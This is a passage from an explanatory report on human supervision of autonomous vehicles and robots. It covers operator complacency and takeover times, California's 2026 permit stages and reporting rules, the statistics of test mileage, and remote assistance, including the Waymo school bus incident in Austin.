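So the volunteers could spot the failures, but when they had other work to do, they stopped checking a system that seemed steady. That makes Uber's decision to merge two jobs look worse. A phone also distracts even more than a tablet. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

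Operators' inattention is partly a reasonable response to experience. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Glancing away on laps like those usually has no consequences, so an operator learns that it is safe. But the operator sees only the software's past successes, which are poor evidence of how it will handle a new situation.

### Getting back into control

An operator who looks up in time still has to work out what is going on. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long that takes when nothing is wrong, in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. According to Claims Journal (2017), 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 rode in a simulated car at 70 miles per hour, with and without another task to do. Requests to take over came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds.

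In University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At about 70 mph, a car travels roughly 60 metres in the shortest of those times and 800 metres in the longest. Drivers were slower and more variable when they had been doing something else. The researchers urged designers to plan for the whole range rather than the average.

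Nobody in the simulator was in danger, so the slowest drivers may have been taking their time, and 25.7 seconds is weak evidence of how long drivers would take in an emergency. But the experiment also made the task easier, because a signal told drivers when to act. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. A safety operator usually has to notice the problem without being asked to take over, and the time available to react starts running out when the danger appears, even if the operator isn't looking.

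### The hardest cases and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to deal with the unusual. Her starting point is that engineers automate everything they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. That remainder is by definition the part nobody could specify in advance.

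Operators who rarely take manual control lose their skill at it, and a formerly experienced operator may now handle the controls like a novice. They also find it hard to recall knowledge they seldom need, and they lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators on manual control used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that feel. Yet a takeover requires more skill than normal running, because it happens when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

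Bainbridge also doubts that anyone can check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people do. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This is easier for a safety operator in a car, since most adults can tell that a car should not drive into a pedestrian. Bainbridge also noted that the early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that a later generation would not have those skills. A safety operator who still drives to work need not lose much ordinary driving skill, but rarely gets to practise recognising, from an apparently normal ride, that this particular software is about to make a mistake.

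### Fewer failures, a weaker check

If a test car makes one dangerous error an hour and its operator catches 95% of them, the operator will miss 50 errors in 1,000 hours.

The engineers improve the software until it makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours. The operator, who now sees almost nothing go wrong, catches only half of these errors. On average, 0.5 errors get through in 1,000 hours, a hundredth of the earlier rate. If every error does the same harm, the public is 100 times safer, so the better software is worth having even though it makes the operator worse at catching errors. The errors that get through would have to be 100 times as harmful on average as before to cancel the gain.

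But the operator now contributes much less. At first, the operator cut uncaught errors per 1,000 hours of driving by a factor of 20, from 1,000 to 50, but now only halves them, from 1 to 0.5. An operator who still caught 95% of errors would miss only 0.05. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would then have an uncaught error every 20 days instead of every two.

An operator who spends four hours a day in the seat would encounter such an error about once in 250 shifts, roughly once a working year. Operators probably can't stay good at catching something so rare unless they practise it elsewhere. The percentages here are invented, and a company would need to measure its own. If it assumes that the operator still catches 95% of errors, it will underestimate the remaining risk tenfold.

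According to slides hosted by NASA, the more work an automated system does, the greater the benefit when it works and the greater the trouble when it fails. As a remedy, the slides propose transparency, which means showing people enough of what the system is doing for them to keep up.

### Keeping operators attentive

A second person in the car can share the watching and discourage the first from picking up a phone. With a display of detected objects, the second person can also make the software's behaviour more transparent. In Tempe, such a display might have shown the software's label for Herzberg changing repeatedly for about four seconds. The NTSB treated the return to two operators as an improvement, but it did not measure how many more errors two people catch, and two bored people can distract each other by chatting. The second operator also doubles the labour cost, which is a reason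 to drop the role as the software improves. In Aurora's late-stage test runs without a co-pilot, the pilot is alone with the most reliable software, which is when the research predicts the most complacency.

Gaze monitoring directly addresses what happened in Tempe. The system Uber installed afterwards sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor, who checks the video. Seven of Vasquez's glances in the final three minutes lasted at least three seconds, so a system like this could have caught her several times, depending on its threshold. It cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is also thinking about it. Bainbridge made the same complaint about an older remedy, requiring operators to copy readings into a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

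Shift limits deal with fatigue and fading attention, but they are long compared with the half hour after which Mackworth's subjects began to miss more skips. Uber used to require a break after at most four and a half hours of driving. Since the crash, it has required one after two hours and allowed at most four hours in the driver's seat per shift. Neither rule would have helped Herzberg, because Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes.

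When real errors are rare, perhaps one a year, the most direct remedy is to add artificial ones, which give operators practice and let the company measure how many they catch. Bainbridge warns against making the automation fail more often, since operators will stop trusting it and may end up doing the whole job themselves while also checking the computer. Deliberate faults would also be dangerous on a public road, so the industry's training guide confines them to closed courses, where the trainee knows that a fault is coming. A signal during an ordinary shift, such as a symbol on the windscreen that the operator has to acknowledge, would be safe and could come without warning. But an operator who reliably notices symbols could still miss a cyclist whom the software has failed to detect.

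None of these measures makes a person reliable enough to be the only protection. Of all Uber's changes, leaving the Volvo's emergency braking on depends least on the operator, because it helps however distracted they are.

### What the test miles can show

Companies can fairly reply that trained operators have supervised many millions of test miles with few serious crashes, so the laboratory findings may exaggerate the problem. Waymo replayed its takeovers in simulation and found that operators do catch real errors.

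A low crash count depends on the car, the operator and other road users together, so it does not show how attentive the operator was. A car with good software and a sleeping operator could have the same record as one with poor software and a very attentive operator, and only the second case is evidence that supervision works.

The count is also a poor measure of the risk of death until the mileage is enormous. If a company drives N miles without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at the usual 95% confidence level. Nine million miles without a death, about as far as all the permit holders in California drove in a year, would be compatible with a rate as high as one death every three million miles. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the test cars could be more than 20 times as deadly and still have gone that far without a death by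 luck.

Uber's own figures looked reassuring until the crash. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if each trip was a full lap. From September 2016 until the crash, its whole test fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and a passer-by vandalised a stopped car in two. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent bollard, and in the other it hit a parked car.

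Nothing in that list indicated that operators were watching their phones. Footage from the cameras inside the cars could have shown this on any ordinary shift, before a crash, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's footage before 18 March.

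## How are human checks withdrawn between testing and deployment?

Developers remove human checks one at a time. Before removing each check, they need evidence that the robot is safe without it, but they have to collect most of that evidence while the check is still in place. For example, tests with an operator on board measure how a car and its operator perform together, so developers can't be sure how the car performs alone until they remove the operator.

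The lunch robot might go through six stages. Its software first runs on a simulated pavement. Then the robot drives around a fenced car park, where someone approves each task. Next, it travels on real pavements with an operator walking beside it. The operator then moves indoors and watches this one robot on a screen. After that, the robot delivers lunches by day in a few streets, and each operator watches several robots. Finally, it works unwatched until it signals for help.

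| Stage | Who can stop the robot | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody needs to | The software copes with recorded and invented scenes, and the simulator's predictions match real runs |
| Fenced trials, each task approved | The person approving, or anyone near a stop button | The robot detects obstacles and stops by itself when a part fails |
| One operator per robot | The operator | Interventions are rare, and replays suggest that few of them prevented a collision |
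| Nobody on board, close remote watching | The robot, or the watcher after a delay | Safe stops work without help, even when the data link fails |
| Limited service | The robot, or remote staff who notice a problem | Crashes and breakdowns stay rare across the whole operating domain |
| Help on request | The robot, or remote staff once it calls them | The company keeps checking the record, since it can still go back a stage |

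Real programmes are less orderly. A company can have robots at several stages at once, and it often goes back a stage or two when it moves into a new city or onto a new type of road. Simulation never stops, because the software needs testing again after each update.

The biggest step is removing the onboard operator. A remote watcher is too slow to prevent most fast collisions, so the robot then has to deal with sudden dangers by itself.

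### California's three permits

California's rules of 28 April 2026 turn part of this sequence into law. A company needs one permit to test with a driver, a second to test without one, and a third to deploy, meaning to operate outside a test programme. The state had issued all three kinds of permit since 2018, but the older rules did not require a set number of miles before a company moved to the next permit, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing.

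California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the first two levels. Before a car goes on a public road, the company must test it under controlled conditions that imitate each operating domain as closely as practicable. It can then test with a driver at the wheel. Before removing the driver, the company must have driven a minimum distance in autonomous mode throughout the operating domain. It must also monitor each car's condition and data link continuously, and its remote assistants must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. The rules do not require a person to watch every car, so close remote watching is optional. Members of the public may ride in test cars, but the company cannot charge them.

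The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to run its cars for an additional distance with nobody at the wheel before it can deploy cars that need no driver.

| Vehicle | Miles with a driver, before driverless testing | Driverless miles, before deployment | Miles for a major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed (at most 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
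| Heavy (10,001 lb or more) | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California | 250,000, at least 50,000 of them in California |

Summaries of these numbers disagree. The Assembly paper lists a requirement of 50,000 test miles with a driver for a light vehicle before either driverless testing or deployment, and omits the driverless miles. That is right only for cars that will still need a driver once deployed. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech gives a combined total for testing with and without a driver of 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one, which matches the text of the rules.

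A company that tests without drivers must complete more test miles before making any of seven kinds of change, including a new type of road, a new area, different hours, or a top speed more than 15 mph above the approved one. For example, a company whose driverless test cars use city streets must put drivers back in for 25,000 miles before it can test driverless cars on freeways. To make the same change to a deployed service, it can drive the 25,000 miles with or without a driver. It must also update its safety case, and can support the update with simulation as well as road tests.

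A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California requires one at every level and lists 14 subjects for it to cover. Four apply only once the driver is gone or the car is deployed: the operating domain, remote operations, how emergency crews should deal with the car, and how passengers might misuse it. A test driver can respond to a confused passenger or a police officer's hand signal, but without a test driver, the company has to show in advance how it will handle such situations.

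Few companies in California have advanced from testing with a driver to deployment without one. In June 2026, 36 had permission to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received a permit to test without one, according to a California State Assembly paper. Three had at some point received a permit to deploy without a driver. The paper names Waymo as the only company that still has a deployment permit, though elsewhere it puts the number at one or two. Permit holders drove 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver.

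Trucks are at the first permit stage. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that in August 2026 Aurora and Kodiak received the first California permits to test them, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. Truck companies can count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states towards each 500,000-mile requirement if they submit the same reports for those miles as California requires.

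### Why California dropped disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies with test permits had to report disengagements to the California DMV every year. The department now considers those reports of little use for judging safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Its statement of reasons says the industry asked for a narrower measure.

The old rule was already narrower than that in one respect. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted a disengagement only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the driver to take over. Each company had to decide which takeovers safety had required, so a cautious company could look worse than a careless one with the same software.

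Four new monthly reports replace the old one. The simplest gives the miles each car drove in autonomous mode. Another covers *system failures*, in which a fault keeps the software from driving reliably and the test driver takes over. Companies must report these even if a simulation suggests that nothing would have happened without the takeover. Waymo's engineers can still use replays to sort takeovers, but not to leave a system failure out of this report.

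A third covers *immobilisations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it away. A car that later drives on by itself does not count, however long it waited. The company must report how long the stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on railway tracks, or was stuck within 50 metres of another of the company's cars. The DMV used to learn of immobilisations only from social media and the news.

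The fourth covers *hard braking* on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts if the car slows by more than 5 metres per second every second for at least half a second, and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) in total. Unnecessary sudden braking makes it more likely that the car behind will hit the test car, and rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

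These reports fit the stages better than a single count did, because a system failure counts only if a test driver takes over, and an immobilisation can happen only when there is no test driver. But a company still has to judge whether its software failed or merely drove badly. For example, the old rule clearly counted a takeover made because a working car had misread a cyclist's intentions, and the new rule may not.

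Fewer hard stops are not always better, either. Uber's software in Tempe was designed to delay hard braking, and the car slowed by only about 6 mph before it hit Elaine Herzberg. That braking would have been too gentle to be included in the hard-braking report.

### What 50,000 miles can prove

If a car makes *r* dangerous errors per mile on average, the chance that it drives *N* miles without one is e^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on *r* after *N* error-free miles is about 3/*N*. After 50,000 error-free miles, the true rate could still be as high as one error every 16,700 miles. After 500,000, it could be as high as one every 167,000.

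A car that killed someone every 16,700 miles on average would be more than 5,000 times as deadly as ordinary American traffic, yet it would have a one-in-twenty chance of finishing its 50,000 miles without a death. Nobody thinks the cars now in testing are anywhere near that dangerous, but that belief has to rest on evidence other than these 50,000 miles.

The miles are better at exposing bad software:

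| True rate of dangerous errors | Chance of none in 50,000 miles | Chance of none in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 miles | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| One per 50,000 miles | 37% | 0.005% |
| One per 500,000 miles | 90% | 37% |
| One per 5 million miles | 99% | 90% |

A car that makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles will almost certainly make one during the test, but a car that makes one every 500,000 miles will finish the test without an error nine times out of ten. A fleet of 1,000 of the safer cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would still make a dangerous error every five days.

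The regulation sets a minimum test distance but no maximum number of failures. The company reports what went wrong, and the DMV decides whether it is acceptable, so the mileage rule mostly ensures that the DMV has a test record to review.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. They put the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have no higher a rate, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. The software would change many times along the way, so the early miles might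 not count as evidence about later versions.

Large fleets can now cover such distances much faster. Waymo's service carries more than half a million trips a week. If the average trip is five miles, which is a guess, its cars cover 275 million miles in about two years. But those cars have no operators, so the company gathers most of the miles that could show whether removing them was safe after it has already done so.

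So the decision has to rest on several kinds of weaker evidence. Minor crashes and near misses are far more common than deaths, so a company can measure their rate in a reasonable time. That rate is useful evidence if software that has few of them also has few fatal crashes, which is plausible but not certain. A simulator can run thousands of versions of a child stepping out from behind a van, but it tests only situations that engineers thought of or recorded, and it can contain their mistaken assumptions. On a closed course, engineers can cut the power to a sensor and see whether the car stops safely.

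The safety case is supposed to combine evidence from simulation, controlled tests and ordinary driving. For example, to support the claim that a car will stop safely if it loses its data link, the company might cut the link in a thousand simulated places and a few dozen real ones, and record what happened when the link dropped on the road. A reviewer can then ask whether this evidence covers tunnels. A total of 50,000 miles driven would not show whether the car had ever lost its link.

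The company writes the safety case, though, and has a strong incentive to make it look good. The California DMV asks companies to describe their evidence, not to submit all of it, because it says the evidence can be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV may consult outside experts, but it must decide whether the remaining risk is "unreasonable", a word that Inside Global Tech notes the rules do not define. A safety case makes it easier to see what a company is relying on, but a regulator still needs the time and skill to find the weak points.

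### Leaving the driver's seat in Austin and California

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of most cars. The monitor could stop the car but could not drive it normally from that seat. In 2026 Tesla began to offer rides with no monitor on board. The change was slow and hard for outsiders to follow. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) could report only that the fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously.

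Tesla could not have done this in California. The state requires a test driver in the driver's seat, so it would have classed the Austin cars as driverless from the first day, even with an employee on board. Tesla would have needed a driverless testing permit, and then a deployment permit before it could charge fares. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* listed Tesla in March 2025 among the companies that could test with a driver.

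A monitor in the passenger seat is an intermediate stage. The monitor can stop a car that is creeping towards a hole in the road and can calm a passenger, but may be little help at speed, when the right response is to steer. A company that counts those miles as supervised should not assume that the supervision was as good as a driver's.

Waymo moved through California's levels much more slowly. It began driverless tests in Phoenix in 2017, and in October 2018 it received California's first permit to test without a safety operator, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). That permit covered highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph, but Waymo did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025.

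Uber has returned to driverless cars through partners. In November 2026 it was testing a robotaxi without a driver together with Nuro, which supplies the software, and the carmaker Lucid. The three companies removed the driver during testing, whereas Tesla removed its monitors from a service that already had paying passengers. It is easier to pause and reconsider during a test, because no customers are waiting for a car.

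### Putting the checks back

California has several times had to reverse the withdrawal of human checks. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. A tiny rounding error had caused the software to register the car as out of position and shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV took away the company's permit, then restored it by late 2022 on condition that a safety driver was on board. A driver might not have prevented this crash, since the average takeover in experiments takes 2.72 seconds. The condition made more sense as protection against other faults the company had not yet found.

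Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's robotaxis blocked traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco in August 2023, the department did not want to do either, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet. That October, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, then set off again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits amid claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

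The 2026 rules let the DMV undo part of an approval by reducing a company's fleet, area, road types or hours, or by requiring a test driver to return under certain conditions. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a severe injury is substantially likely unless the department acts before it finishes investigating.

Waymo's freeway service was a prominent test of this power. The company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix, and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Starting 11 November,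 the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

The department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, despite an earlier restriction and fixes made after similar incidents in May. Waymo replied that the latest events on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries. Both can be right, because a car that enters a closure at freeway speed can endanger workers even if it hits no one. Waymo also paused freeway rides elsewhere, having offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*.

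A mileage requirement could easily miss a fault like this. Suppose a car meets an active freeway closure once every 1,000 miles, or 25 times in 25,000 test miles. If it handles all 25 correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, or one closure in nine, at the same 95% confidence level. The 1,000-mile figure is invented, but for any rare situation the relevant evidence is how many times the car has met it, not how many miles it has driven. Waymo's cars had been carrying the public on freeways for months, and the company had already issued a fix for this fault.

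The order bars Waymo from driverless rides and driverless tests on California freeways, but its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. The company can test on freeways with a driver, so there it is back at the stage of one operator per car. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

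### Taking down a humanoid's fence

Factory and warehouse robots go through a similar step when they leave a fenced work cell. When Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, began moving boxes in a Georgia warehouse in 2024, the company kept people out of the robot's working area. The fence served the same purpose as the operator in a test car, without depending on a person's attention.

A company that runs a humanoid behind a fence for thousands of hours can learn whether the robot moves boxes reliably and how often it falls. The company can use the fall rate to estimate the danger of letting people share the floor with the robot. But these tests do not show how the robot behaves when someone walks up behind it, because the fence keeps people away.

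Suppose ten humanoids each work 4,000 hours a year and fall once every 500 hours, for a total of 80 falls a year. If the fence comes down and a person is within reach 5% of the time, about four of those falls will happen next to someone. The real number would probably be higher, because people also get in the way and bump into things.

To get down to one such fall in ten years, the company would have to make falls 40 times rarer, keep people away from the robots 40 times more effectively, or combine the two. For example, it could make falls four times rarer and use floor scanners that make a robot crouch before anyone comes close, but the scanners would have to work nine times out of ten. The company can test both in the cell, with a dummy on wheels in place of the person, before it removes any of the fence.

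## How do people help a driverless vehicle from a distance?

When a driverless car is unsure what to do, it can send a question to a person in an office, who usually answers within seconds and then moves on to another car. Much of what the public knows about these exchanges comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he wrote to seven companies: the trucking company Aurora and the passenger-car developers May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He published their replies with *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office.

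### One request, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi arrives at an airport to pick someone up and finds traffic cones across its usual lane. Motional's letter describes how its cars handle unusual traffic controls in a pickup area. The car stops, requests help, and sends information about the scene with a proposed plan, which might be to wait behind coaches until the lane clears. A remote agent looks at the feeds from the outside cameras and sensors, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to reach the outer lane.

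After the agent answers, the software checks the surroundings again just before the car pulls out, and keeps it stopped if, for example, someone has pushed a luggage trolley into the way. If the agent can't solve the problem, the car remains stopped and Motional can send a field crew.

Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when the software could confidently continue without it, and the software keeps making decisions while it waits for an answer. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of these requests itself before an agent answers. Each request goes to an agent with the right certification. Some agents only check whether a cabin is empty or clean, while others suggest a way around an obstacle. A more experienced group, the Event Response Team, handles crashes and dealings with the police.

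A Waymo car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, but the wait can be much longer when many cars send requests at once, as they did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Even a short wait can make an answer out of date. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7 metres in five seconds, enough to get from the pavement into the car's path.

The car has to check the remote agent's answer against fresh sensor readings. A video in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) shows a car that delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, then rejoins the road when the agent suggests it.

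A car can check a suggested path for obstacles. An answer to a factual question, such as whether a street is closed, is harder to check, because the car often requests help when its own sensors can't settle the matter. The final check therefore protects well against driving into something, but much less well against a false answer.

### Advising and driving

The companies give their remote staff different powers. The signal delays in this table are one-way, and several come from the companies' later correspondence with Markey's office.

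| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Las Vegas |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 ms | United States |
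| Tesla | Advise, move the car a short distance, or drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Austin, Texas; Palo Alto, California |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Worst case 333 ms | United States |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets remote staff drive on public roads. Its agents first try smaller steps, such as changing the route, rebooting a system, or nudging the car forwards or backwards. If nothing else works, an agent can take direct control once the car has stopped or almost stopped. Tesla calls this a last resort. It lets staff move a car out of a bad position without waiting for the police or a field crew.

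The speed cap limits how far a car travels before it responds to a remote driver. Tesla has not published its delay, but with Waymo's American round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds, a car would travel 5.4 metres at 40 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph, not counting the driver's reaction time.

Tesla's remote drivers have hit things even at low speed. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes. In July 2025 an operator took over a car that would not move forward, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026 another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May a third hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston. Network delay is unlikely to explain that crash, since a car at 2 mph moves only about 27 centimetres during a 0.3-second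 delay. The operator did not know about the stump, which someone standing on the grass might have found.

As Electrek observes, every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, because crash reports only cover collisions. Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff have driven cars remotely without a crash, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. But Tesla had only about three active cars in Houston, so even one crash during remote driving there is a reason to ask for that number.

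Waymo has built a tool for a similar emergency. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. It gives an agent much less control than Tesla's does, but it suggests that Waymo also expects that advice won't be enough in rare cases.

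### Does it matter that some agents are abroad?

About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and good English, but not an American licence. Waymo trains them on local road rules and leaves the most complex incidents to its American staff. None of the other six companies uses agents abroad.

Markey's office objects that agents abroad may not know American traffic law and that their connection is slower. Waymo replies that a signal's route through the network affects the delay more than physical distance does. Its two American sites have the same delay, although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. But the median delay to the Philippines is two-thirds longer.

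That difference is small when the agent is only giving advice. It adds 0.2 seconds to a round trip, so an answer that would have taken five seconds takes 5.2, and a pedestrian walks another 28 centimetres in the extra time. The time the agent spends looking at the scene matters far more. But a remotely driven car at 40 mph would travel an extra 3.6 metres before it responded. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance.

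A lost connection could cause more trouble than a slow one. The companies design their vehicles to stay stopped or pull over if the connection drops. Markey's office points out that this approach depends on the vehicle being able to reach a safe place without the advice it requested. That is probably easy for a robotaxi already stopped in a quiet pickup lane, but harder for a truck on a freeway.

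Agents' working conditions might affect the quality of their answers more than a delay of a fifth of a second does. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, with lunch and other breaks, while May Mobility's agents get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo assesses its agents on how quickly and accurately they handle requests. Slow answers hold up passengers and traffic, but judging agents on speed could encourage them to guess when the situation is unclear.

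### What the companies keep secret

In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty, including its Event Response Team, for some 3,000 vehicles. By October, the fleet had grown to around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staffing figure, so outsiders can't tell whether each agent now covers more cars.

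All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding how well its cars perform. May Mobility said companies measure these things differently, so the numbers could be misleading. Motional instead disclosed that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were to help cars get past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. That suggests its cars have become better at passing obstacles, but the total number of requests could still have gone up.

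A raw count would indeed be hard to interpret. Waymo's count would include questions the cars resolved themselves, and a cautious car might ask more often than a reckless one. Publishing the count could also do harm. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) warns that pressure to reduce requests can discourage a company from having its cars ask when they should. Markey also asked how often a person's input changed what the vehicle was going to do. That figure would have avoided most of these problems, but the companies did not provide it either.

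The most useful safety figure would be how often agents give a wrong answer that the car acts on. Some details of at least one such case are public.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

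Three other vehicles then overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle went past on its own side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

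The car was right to stop, and its question contained the correct explanation, but the human's wrong answer overrode that response. Waiting for the bus to leave would have done little harm because the car was empty, whereas moving could have put a child at risk. When the risks are this uneven, a "No" must be extremely reliable for the car to act on it.

A car that is already fairly sure should not decide on the basis of one person's answer alone, even if that person is nearly always right. Suppose a fleet stops for 1,000 buses whose signals might be active, and 950 of them are. Agents who are asked whether the signals are active answer correctly 98% of the time. They wrongly say "No" for 19 of the 950 buses with active signals, and rightly say "No" for 49 of the other 50. Of the 68 "No" answers, 19 are wrong, so cars that always obey will illegally pass a bus 28% of the times that an agent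 tells them to go.

If only 500 of the 1,000 buses had active signals, the agents would wrongly say "No" 10 times and rightly say it 490 times, so 2% of their "No" answers would be wrong. These numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not reported how confident the car's software was in Austin. But they suggest a safer way for Waymo to use its agents. When the software has strong evidence of active signals, a second person could check the agent's answer, or the car could wait until its cameras show the stop arms folding in.

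Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an out-of-date picture because of a slow connection, but neither is a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo requires its agents to hold a licence. The stop arms were still out when the car set off, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them too. Perhaps passing traffic made the bus's signals seem to be off. In November 2026, the NTSB still had its school bus investigation open and had not announced a cause, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

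Remote assistance explains only some of Waymo's trouble with school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, Waymo traced an earlier series of violations to its own software. After an update that reached most of the fleet in September 2025, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive off to make room. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this fault, and no collisions. NHTSA reported a case that September in which a car stopped for a bus and then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off.

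Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, almost two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street. NHTSA later found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after that date. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March.

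NHTSA has not said how many of the later incidents involved an agent's answer. If most did not, better agents would solve only a small part of the problem. If many did, a software fix that made the cars stop reliably could still fail, because an agent could tell them to go.

### Are remote assistants drivers?

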